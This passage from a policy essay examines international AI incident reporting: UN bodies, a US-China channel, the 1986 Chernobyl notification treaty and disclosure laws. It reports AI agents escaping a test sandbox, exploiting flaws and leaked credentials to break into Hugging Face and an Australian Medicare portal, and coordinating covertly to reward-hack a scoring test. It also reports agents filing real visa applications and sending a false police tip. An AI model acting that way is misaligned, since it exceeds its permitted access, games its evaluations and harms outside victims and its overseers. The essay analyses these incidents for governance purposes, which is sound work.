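Kratsios uses similar language when he says that UN bodies should share best practices to build domestic capacity. But he would leave the rest of the work to each government separately, while Kerry would give it to groups of governments. Kerry and his colleagues wrote in 2021 that no country acting alone could make ethical AI pervasive. The UN office in New York would look much the same under either approach, but only Kerry's would give a German official someone to call about an American incident.

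Russia objects more narrowly to the choice of UN body. Its representative told the Security Council in September 2025 that he found it hard to see how AI in general fitted the Council's mandate for peace and security, and he complained that Western states held too many of the 15 seats. Neither objection would apply to an agency open to all UN members.

A UN confined to norms and training could still do much to help incident reporting without receiving any reports itself. Its members could agree on the common definition that Bengio asked for and on a short form for alerts, so that countries could understand each other's warnings. The UN could also pay for a technically trained contact in every country. Regional groups or pairs of governments would then pass on the alerts.

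This arrangement would have two weaknesses. People who write definitions without seeing the reports learn slowly, if at all, which cases their definitions miss, and nobody would be obliged to call the contact whom the UN had trained in a small country. So this position is a good argument for keeping case reports, and probably alerts, with bodies other than the UN. It gives little reason to oppose the UN setting the terms for a pooled record, because the position's supporters would leave the setting of common terms to the UN.

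### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Leaving incident sharing to groups of like-minded states would leave a gap between the United States and China, which are not like-minded. By the summer of 2026, the American-led Pax Silica initiative on supply chains for chips and AI had 24 signatories, and 29 countries had signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Tanner and colleagues do not describe incident reporting as a task of either. If an American AI agent attacked Chinese hospitals, or a Chinese agent attacked American ones, the two governments would need another way to discuss it.

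In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Arab News reported that before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, American and Chinese officials had discussed a notification system for common threats, which would cover AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, focused on it in his talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the meeting. The presidents met in Washington on 24 September, the day after Kratsios had warned the Security Council about global governance. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that late on 25 September the White House published a list of results, which included the channel and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, to meet by November.

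China's foreign ministry described the same two things in similar words, but the governments disagree on what to call the channel. The White House said both sides would refer to the technology as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese statement refers to a "communication channel for AI incidents" and a "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published in November. The difference may only reflect vanity, but it suggests that the two governments wrote their statements separately and may still have to settle finer points of definition.

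The larger gaps concern what the channel would cover and who would staff it. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked in comments to the news agency AFP whether the text defines an incident, and who would staff each end of the channel. An incident could mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash.

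The hospital case shows why these questions matter in practice. Suppose the escaped agent belongs to an American company and the hospitals are in Shanghai. The rules could require Washington to call when the company first notices that the agent is missing, when the agent reaches a Chinese network, or only when patients lose their appointments. If Washington had to call as soon as an agent went missing, many of its warnings would be about agents that never got anywhere. If it could wait until patients lost their appointments, the Chinese would usually know already. It also matters who answers the call. Bessent negotiated the channel, but a finance official who took the call would have to find whoever was deciding at that moment whether a foreign state was attacking the hospitals.

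Christopher LaRoche, a researcher, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on 15 November that the channel is mainly for that decision. He called a hotline a possible "step in the right direction". He wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

A reassurance of that sort is quick, like an alert, but it works only if the sender can say "this one is ours, and nobody ordered it" and the other side believes it. The alert about the booking software was useful even though the sender did not know whose agent it was. The American government could give such a reassurance only if the company had already told it. The message also needs just one recipient. A universal body would add very little, and having many other recipients could make an embarrassed government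 slower to own up.

The channel could broaden to include exchanging case reports once both sides had investigated, but there is little sign of that so far. Bessent said early in November that he expected to exchange best practices on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. Both are worth discussing, but neither addresses when officials should use the channel. Kyle Chan, of Brookings, thought a grand bargain or an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

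Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. By the Chinese account, both sides promised more cooperation on AI and drug controls, but they announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The channel had been announced two months earlier, but Veja reported that the two governments still had to settle its details and were expected to do so within days. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported the next day that new American restrictions on AI chips were straining the relationship. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

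Even in that state, it gives some support to the case for UN-level reporting. The American government has accepted that one state may owe another a message when an AI system does something dangerous, and it has accepted this with China, its chief rival, on a subject where it says the two are in a race. So it cannot easily argue that notifying other countries about AI incidents is incompatible with sovereignty or amounts to global governance. It is also harder to explain why the United States could trust China with a warning but not Australia or Kenya.

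Sceptics can answer that the channel is what American policy was meant to produce. In New Delhi, Kratsios had hoped that countries' pursuit of AI sovereignty would become an occasion for "bilateral diplomacy". A channel between two governments has no secretariat, no vote and no third country asking questions. Each side gives information to the one government that can give something comparable back, and either can stop whenever it likes. Reporting to the UN offers the United States none of these advantages. It would tell some 190 governments about its companies' failures, and most have no frontier companies whose failures they could report in return. Having dealt with the rival it worries about most, Washington may see even less reason to join a wider system. Whether such a system would be worth much without the United States is a separate dispute.

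The channel also leaves most countries no better off. It would not obviously have covered the best-known AI incidents of 2026. China was neither the source nor the target when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, the Australian government's website and several American government websites. A line to Beijing would not have helped the Australian prime minister, although Australia is a close ally of the United States.

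The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) described three parallel efforts that autumn: coalitions of like-minded states, a "narrow" deal between Washington and Beijing, and the UN's young universal processes, where the others "might eventually meet". If Washington and Beijing agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call, other governments will have a working model to copy, one that the United States has already signed. But they would inherit its limits too. A national security threshold, which officials discussed before the summit, would exclude most near misses, and governments would learn the most from pooling records of those cases.

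## Whether UN processes are too slow for frontier AI

Frontier AI companies replace their best models within weeks or months, while the UN needs years to set up a new institution. After the Security Council's debate on AI in September 2025, the Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, wrote that many of the procedures the UN uses to respond to threats date from "an era of telegrams", while the threats themselves now emerge very quickly.

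People who run UN meetings say much the same. When the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told governments and companies not to wait for all 193 member states to agree on a common structure (Donmez, 2026). She was talking about protecting children from AI, but her advice applies at least as well to an escaped agent. Rein Tammsaar, a Co-Chair of the Dialogue, said that AI was developing faster than governments could respond.

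Sceptics can add that the UN is slow because it includes every country, which is also why its supporters value it. The Center on International Cooperation observed in September that this inclusiveness gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes agreement on anything substantial harder. A text that 193 governments accept will probably be vague, and by the time they accept it, the AI systems they had in mind may no longer be in use. Waiting for evidence adds further delay. According to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026), the UN's own Scientific Panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers want reliable data before they act, but the technology has often changed by the time the data exist.

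The events of July 2026 fit this argument closely. The first Dialogue closed on 7 July. On 8 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the public internet. By 13 July, when the next Dialogue was still 42 weeks away, they had broken into Hugging Face.

But this argument treats three delays as one: how long governments take to agree on a reporting system, how long the system takes to pass on an alert, and how long officials take to revise the rules as models change. An institution can be slow at one of these and quick at another.

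### The UN's calendar and the models' calendar

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into an index of how capable each model is. Epoch found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, each for less than 100 days and for a median of about seven weeks.

The table sets the UN's calendar against that figure. The last column divides the weeks between steps by seven.

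| Step | Date | Weeks since the previous step | Equivalent in median leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly creates the Panel and the Dialogue | 26 August 2025 | – | – |
| First Dialogue, Geneva | 6–7 July 2026 | 45 | 6.4 |
| Co-Chairs' summary | 8 September 2026 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Second Dialogue, New York | 3–4 May 2027 | 34 | 4.8 |
| Review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on technology | September 2027 | 17–21 | 2.4–3.0 |

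The UN therefore needs 88 weeks to get from the resolution to the second Dialogue, enough time for the lead in frontier AI to change hands 12 or 13 times at the recent rate. Writing the summary of the first Dialogue took longer than a typical model stays in the lead. The first Co-Chairs finished their work with that summary. The General Assembly's president appointed their successors, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, on 16 October, so the process had no chairs for more than five weeks.

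The comparison somewhat overstates the pace of change. Epoch AI counts any rise in the estimated score as a new lead, even one within the margin of error. For instance, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro, with an estimated score of 161.3 against 157.9, but their confidence intervals overlap. If Epoch AI counted only statistically significant changes, several leads would be moderately longer. A new leading model from the same company may also well fail in the same ways as the old one.

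None of the steps in the table would create a reporting system either. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the new Co-Chairs have to consult governments to reach "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into the review in September 2027. Incident reporting would first have to become a priority area. The Dialogue grew out of an agreement governments reached in September 2024, and it first met 22 months later. If governments agreed in principle on incident reporting at the 2027 review and then took another 22 months, the first report would arrive in July 2029, three years after the attack on Hugging Face.

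That projection is a guess from one case, but that case was easier for the UN than a reporting office would be. The Dialogue only had to hold a meeting, while a reporting office would need secure communications, technical staff, and governments willing to use them.

### Five months from Chernobyl to a treaty

Governments have moved much faster than this. A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. Five months later, on 26 September, a special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a treaty on warning other countries of such accidents. It took effect on 27 October. If governments had moved that fast after the attack on Hugging Face, they would have had a treaty ready to sign by mid-December 2026.

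A state must report an accident if it has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another country's radiological safety. The accident must also involve a facility or activity listed in the IAEA text, such as a nuclear reactor, a waste facility or the transport of nuclear fuel.

The state must then "forthwith" tell the countries that are or may be physically affected, saying what happened, when and where. It adds further details as they become available, including the presumed cause, the size and nature of the release, the weather, and the protective measures taken or planned. In the terms used for AI, the first message is an alert, and the updates could eventually form the start of a case report.

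The reporting state can contact the affected countries directly or go through the IAEA. When the agency receives a notice, it must immediately inform its members and any other country that may be affected, and it supplies later details to those that ask. It doesn't have to investigate before passing the message on. Each state names a contact point that, like the IAEA's own desk, must be reachable at all hours. The IAEA's annual conference would be far too slow for a radioactive cloud, but it plays no part in sending a warning.

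Several things made agreement quick, and most of them are missing for AI. The IAEA had existed since 1957, and in 1985 it had published voluntary guidelines on this kind of notice, which the drafters could build on. The treaty provided for notices but not for inspectors or penalties. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had called for an international warning system in May, so the government with the most reason to be embarrassed was not blocking the talks. AI has no such agency and no agreed definition of an incident, and the government of the United States, where OpenAI is based, rejects global governance of AI.

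The Convention's quick entry into force is less impressive than it looks, because only three states had to consent before the thirty-day countdown could start. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so on the first day, according to the treaty record of the United Nations (1986). Denmark and Norway had no nuclear power stations, so they were far more likely to receive a warning than to send one. The countries with the largest nuclear industries were not yet bound.

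Still, negotiators of an AI treaty could copy that low threshold. If the treaty needed only three members to take effect, the slowest of the 193 UN member states couldn't delay it. Countries without frontier companies could prepare contacts and reporting forms while they waited for others to join.

The way other countries learned of Chernobyl supports the case for a duty to report, but it also shows where the analogy with AI fails. On 28 April, two days after the explosion, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. The Soviet government had known about the accident but acknowledged it only that evening, after Swedish officials questioned Moscow. A duty to notify is designed to prevent such silence, and an earlier message could have given Sweden up to two more days to prepare.

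Hugging Face, like Sweden, detected the problem before the source notified it. But instruments and wind patterns can help trace radioactive material back to a reactor, while an intrusion by an AI agent may reveal very little about which company's model is running. OpenAI, as far as its own account shows, didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. A legal duty to notify "forthwith" cannot speed up a report when the company doesn't know it has anything to report.

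### What an alert could have said in July 2026

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, so we can reconstruct roughly what anyone could have told other governments, and when. OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking skills in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out through previously unknown flaws in a piece of supporting software, then used login credentials that other people had left exposed online. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

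By 14 July, one day after the intrusion ended, Hugging Face had probably noticed something, since its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week". An alert that day could have warned the many AI developers who use the platform that an automated intruder had been working its way through it, and told them to replace their credentials. The alert could not have named the culprit, because even after the company's public notice, Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack, or whether it was a commercial service or one that anyone could download, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.

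The message would have been useful but worrying, because a government reading it could not have ruled out a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged odd behaviour in its research systems. On 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced, and the companies realised they might be investigating the same event. Until then, the public knew only that the attacker was an AI agent framework, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported.

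So an alert sent after one week could have included the most important facts: the agents belonged to OpenAI, nobody had ordered the attack, and the company had begun to contain them. The sender could have told other organisations to look for exposed credentials and for unexpected traffic from software of the same general type. A careful sender would not have described the flaw, because the software's maker was still fixing it.

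OpenAI (2026) published most of this on 21 July and called its findings preliminary. The first notice mentioned an "even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like a model about to go on sale. A week later the company explained that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release. It also disclosed that the agents had got into four accounts at four other services during the incident. A UN alert would have needed the same corrections, so an alert system needs a way to send corrections to everyone who received the original alert.

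After six weeks, there was too much material for an alert. OpenAI's report ran to 37 pages, and outside investigators published another 91 the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

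Those findings are valuable to people who design tests or decide how closely to watch agents, and these people can wait. No reader needed the findings on 14 July to protect a network. The wait may also be longer than six weeks. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and looked mostly at one week of activity. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full investigation into the causes of such an incident could take weeks or months, although narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. If a UN office had then taken another month to translate and circulate a case report, little would have been lost.

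The alert is the harder test of the UN's speed. A week passed between the end of the intrusion and the discovery of its source, and OpenAI told the public a day later. A relay like the IAEA's, which forwards a message without checking it, might have added an hour or two. That would have been a tiny share of the total delay, most of which came before any government had anything to send. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a quicker response.

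A UN relay would be too slow for some purposes. At one stage the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A warning passed from the company to its government, then to a UN office, another government and finally the victim would have been a poor way to stop them, and OpenAI needed to telephone Hugging Face instead. Even the World Health Organization's 24-hour deadline for governments to report certain health emergencies would be too long for an attack this fast.

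OpenAI believes that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is untested and comes from the company that missed the attack. If it is right, an international message sent within an hour of the alert could have reached other countries before the break-in, provided somebody knew which countries or companies to warn. A message that waited for a foreign ministry's approval might have arrived too late.

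A UN alert would therefore mainly help organisations that the agent had not yet reached. In the hospital example, the hospital already under attack needs a call from the company. An office with a contact in every country could save the other hospitals hours, but only if those contacts could reach them quickly.

### Whether lessons outlast the model

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the hacking. The detailed reports came out a month later. If their lessons had applied only to that model, they would have been out of date when published, and a pooled record of such reports would be only of historical interest.

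Some lessons do go out of date, and faster than Epoch AI's seven weeks. In early July, before the attack, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the supporting software. It rebuilt the software, closed the routes they had used and restarted its tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents were on the internet again, and they later got past the outbound controls through a flaw nobody had known about. The advice to close the original routes was out of date after about two days, although the models had not changed.

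The broader advice has aged much better. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the durable lessons predate the incident: isolating any system that runs untrusted code, limiting what each account can do, and using credentials that soon expire. SANS, which tracks security threats, considers the attacker's speed and autonomy new, but not its techniques. This is weaker support for UN reporting than it seems, because security teams already knew the advice without a UN record. A record could still show them how often others had ignored it, and with what results.

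Other lessons are specific to AI but apply to more than one model. OpenAI found that its agents were "reward hacking", which means getting credit for a task without doing it in the intended way. It says the problem occurs in all current frontier language models. The hacking test contained 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Persistent agents given impossible problems are therefore likely to look for another way to pass, and there is no obvious reason why newer models would be exempt.

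A later event at OpenAI supports the same point. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found access keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the supporting software, so changing the model had not removed the danger.

Evidence that safeguards work goes out of date sooner than warnings do. After the attack, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the instructions and controls from its ordinary products. A reader in 2027 can still rely on the warning that agents may break out of a test, but the finding that certain controls held them back needs retesting on every more capable model. A pooled record should give the model and date for each such finding, so that nobody relies on an old one.

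The 1986 Convention also suggests how to write rules that don't need constant revision. It refers to "any nuclear reactor", wherever it is, and bases the duty to report on what an accident releases, so it still covers the many reactors designed since then. The IAEA sets out the reporting procedure in an operations manual, which it can update without a new treaty, and now accepts notices through a web portal.

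An AI treaty could likewise require a report whenever a frontier system causes serious harm across a border, and let technical staff maintain the list of frontier models. If diplomats set the list at the yearly Dialogue, they could expect about six new leading models before the next meeting. A small office could update the list in an afternoon. But governments would have to let that office decide whose companies fall under the rules, and some would refuse.

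Near misses are more difficult, because officials have to describe something that hasn't yet done any harm. In May, two months before the attack, OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for each other in the shared software. A reporting form drafted in 2025 is unlikely to have had a box for that. The report would have gone under "other", if a company had thought it worth reporting at all. This is a weakness in a pooled record that changes its categories once a year, though analysts can reclassify old reports if each one includes a plain description of what happened. The Panel's evidence dilemma is a reason to start collecting those descriptions before the categories are right.

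### Where the delay does damage

The serious obstacle is the time it takes to agree on the system. This delay harms alerts most, because an alert that should have gone out in 2026 is no use in 2029. A UN office, if one ever opens, could still compile case reports and pooled records. The two accounts of the Hugging Face attack will still be available, for example, and staff could add them to the record in their first week. They could not recover incidents that companies and governments never wrote up, so national authorities need to keep good files in the meantime.

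The time needed to send a message is a problem only for alerts, and it depends mostly on how the office is designed. If the office has to verify each warning or put it to a committee of member states, the sceptics are right and governments should not use it in an emergency. If it forwards messages as the IAEA does, it could be quick enough to protect places that an attack has not reached. Slow revision matters most to the pooled record. It makes new kinds of near miss hard to count, but the record would still be useful.

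So the sceptics have a strong argument against waiting for the UN before setting up an alert system. Governments that want one soon would do better to start with whoever is willing, as Baerbock suggested for protecting children. But the G7 has shown that a small group is not necessarily quick.

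## Whether the facts stay inside private firms

Before news of an AI incident could reach the UN, the company running the system would have to notice what the system had done and tell a government, and that government would have to tell the others. Sceptics doubt that the facts get as far as the government. If they are right, even a fast, neutral and well-staffed UN office would have no reports to pass on.

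Sometimes the victim notices an incident first, as Hugging Face did in July and Sweden did after Chernobyl. The victim's government can then send an alert without the AI company's help. But some victims notice nothing, and even those that do can't write the case report, because only the company has the records of what it asked its agents to do.

### How long the companies took

The table below lists four incidents from 2026. The dates for Anthropic's two cases come from *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Those for the Australian case come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. A dash means that these accounts don't give the date.

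| Incident | When it happened | Company knew | Victim heard from company | Public heard | Time to notice, then to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July | 7 days, then same day |
| OpenAI agent breaks into Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Up to 54 days, then at least 29 |
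| Anthropic model files US visa applications | May to August | – | – | By 9 October | – |
| Anthropic model sends false tip to police | July | Late September | Early October | By 9 October | 2–3 months, then under 3 weeks |

The Medicare case is the best documented. OpenAI's research team asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, it broke into a statistics portal that another agency, Services Australia, runs for the Medicare health scheme. It read parts of the internal program files and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

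Nobody at Services Australia appears to have noticed the intrusion. The agency learned of it from an OpenAI email on 10 September. The Australian prime minister put the delay at 84 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, but that figure counts from the American date of the intrusion (18 June) to the Australian date of the email. The delay was 83 days in Australian time.

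OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past records that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company took up to 54 days to notice the incident and at least 29 more to tell the victim. A legal deadline could have shortened only the second delay, and searching billions of runs is hard even for a company that wants to find incidents.

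Australia caused part of the delay. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for security tips from the public, which also attracted hoaxes. Staff checked it once a day, and they opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. By 15 September they had confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and taken the portal offline. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. A UN office relying on a report from Canberra would probably have waited at least as long. Governments could fix this part of the delay cheaply by publishing a contact for AI companies and having someone on duty.

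Australian officials did not disclose the breach immediately either. On 18 September the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia said he would seek OpenAI's agreement to make nothing public without mutual consent. The public learned of the breach six days later, when the prime minister announced it in New York, as SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

Anthropic's cases are odder and did less damage. The company asked a model to fill in a practice copy of an American visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. In another test, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, who later criticised the delay of roughly two months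 in detecting and reporting it.

In all four cases the company eventually told someone outside. But this list can't include incidents that companies never noticed or kept to themselves, and nobody knows how many there are. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because it searched old records. A company that never searches will have less to report and will look safer. This is a serious problem for a pooled record, because an analyst counting reports by company could be measuring how hard each one searched.

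OpenAI has since set itself a timetable for disclosing incidents. On 16 September, six days after its email to Australia, it published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare intrusion. According to news reports that an Australian official passed on, OpenAI would publish incidents ready for disclosure within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Incidents that affect a third party go on the company's "Slow Track", where it intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible.

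Firms have good reason to delay publishing such cases, since the victim may still need to fix the vulnerability, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim. OpenAI also set its own timetable, and can change it whenever keeping to it becomes inconvenient.

### What the law would have required

The European Union has the broadest binding rules. Under its AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". A code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

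California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. In November, an expert panel convened by the governor proposed cutting this to 48 hours and widening the range of incidents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). New York's RAISE Act sets a window of about 72 hours, as GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* notes, but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

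The AI Incident Reporting Act, one of several bills before Congress, would give developers of designated models seven days to report incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

The next table applies each deadline to the Medicare intrusion, assuming each rule was in force and covered the case. The deadlines run from 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have learned of the intrusion.

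| Rule | Deadline after discovery | Status in December 2026 | OpenAI's report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Applies to signatories | 17 August |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | In force | 27 August |
| California panel's proposal | 48 hours | Proposal | 14 August |
| New York's RAISE Act | About 72 hours | In force from January 2027 | 15 August |
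| AI Incident Reporting Act | 7 days | Bill in Congress | 19 August |

Even the longest of these deadlines expired two weeks before OpenAI's email. But the two rules already in force probably didn't cover the case. Under SB 53, as California's legislature passed it in 2025, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. An intrusion into a health statistics portal is unlikely to meet either test.

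The EU's reporting duty applies to companies that put models on the European market, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before release. Legislators seem to have expected AI systems to cause harm after customers started using them, but the best-known incidents of 2026 happened during the companies' own experiments. The Medicare agent was running on an internal model, and the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's two cases also came out of testing.

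The reports would also have gone to Brussels or Sacramento, not Canberra, so a reporting law can work as intended and still leave the victim's government uninformed. SB 53 does not require California to pass a report to the federal government or a foreign one. The Gladewater Mirror's account of the congressional bill mentions sharing reports with American intelligence agencies and police, and telling congressional leaders about the gravest cases within 48 hours, but does not mention informing the country where the damage occurred.

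### The United States without a federal duty

No federal statute or regulation specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, the Spanish version of Lee and Hedlin's October article for Project Syndicate. Companies may still have to report some cyberattacks under general rules, but those rules were designed mainly for victims of an attack and are poorly suited to a company whose own agent is the attacker.

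The White House Accord, which the president and leading AI companies signed in September, commits the companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but Lee and Hedlin point out that it neither requires them to notify a regulator nor sets any deadline. It is also voluntary, although President Trump has called it "morally binding".

The administration began asking developers to report more in October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. Its new Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up to recommend AI policy, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, but no statute required this. The group assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, to design a process for companies to report breaches and other incidents to federal officials.

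Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the group. He used the visa case to explain why it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The group's recommendations are due within 120 days of 4 October, or by around 1 February 2027. Michael sounded warier of Congress. He told a conference in November that "535 legislators" might write a rule that could "kill the industry", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

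The most detailed federal text so far is the ten voluntary practices that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published on 16 October. It contains the definition that SB 53 lacks. A "control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition applies even if nobody outside the company is harmed, so the visa applications would probably count. Near misses have a separate category.

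The definition excludes incidents in which a criminal tricked or directed the agent, because somebody instructed it. If a gang used a model to shut down a hospital, that would not count as a control incident, although the UN would surely want to hear about it.

According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs that let investigators reconstruct what an agent did, to notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, and to share incidents and near misses with the government after meeting any legal duties. A company that did all this would have most of the information needed for an alert and a case report, but companies are not required to do it all.

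It is also unclear who in Washington could make good use of the reports. One of the two offices meant to receive voluntary reports, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The Associated Press puts the center's annual budget at $10 million, while Lee and Hedlin put it at $15 million. Either is a fraction of what the center's British counterpart spends.

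Congress may yet change this. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, would require companies training the most capable models to report safety incidents and submit to outside review. The original bill would also have moved the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By the end of November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it to expand incident reporting and override only state laws with weaker requirements (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Democrats take control of both houses in January, which improves the chances of a reporting requirement, but the president might not sign it.

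### What a channel between two governments would lack

Lee and Hedlin wrote about the planned channel between Washington and Beijing, but their argument also applies to the UN. A government can pass on only the information it has. Information about an incident inside an AI company has to come from the company, and neither country's rules reliably get it to the government. They conclude that both governments should fix their domestic rules if they want the channel to work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, likewise says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country first needs a system that requires its major companies to report serious incidents.

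China's difficulty differs from America's because its government has broad authority over technology companies and faces no hostile legislature. GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, writes that Chinese frameworks require rapid reporting of serious incidents. But the binding rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Regulators can inspect the data and algorithms behind such a service. A newer Chinese framework mentions models that break out of test environments, but it is only guidance. An escape like the one at OpenAI in July, by a model the company never meant to release, might therefore not trigger a binding duty to report in China either.

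Lee and Hedlin add that several Chinese bodies share oversight of AI, including the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the planning commission. Many of the people with the most technical experience work in private research institutes, which have no right to demand a company's internal logs. An official in Beijing could have the power to order a report but lack the expertise to tell whether it was complete.

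The sceptics are right about American law, but a channel would still have some information to pass on. OpenAI reported to Australia, and Anthropic reported to the State Department and the Philadelphia police. A government could have turned any of these reports into a short message to other governments, but it couldn't rely on getting the next one, or getting it in time.

Voluntary reporting also makes comparisons between countries misleading. In December 2025, the American Security Project's *ASP AI Imperative 2030 Report Reveals Divide Between US and China* found that roughly 80% of leading American AI companies published information on new risks from their products, while none of the 15 largest Chinese companies published an equivalent report. A pooled record built from voluntary reports would therefore contain mostly American incidents. American politicians would then have reason to complain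 that openness made their companies look bad, and the companies would have reason to disclose less.

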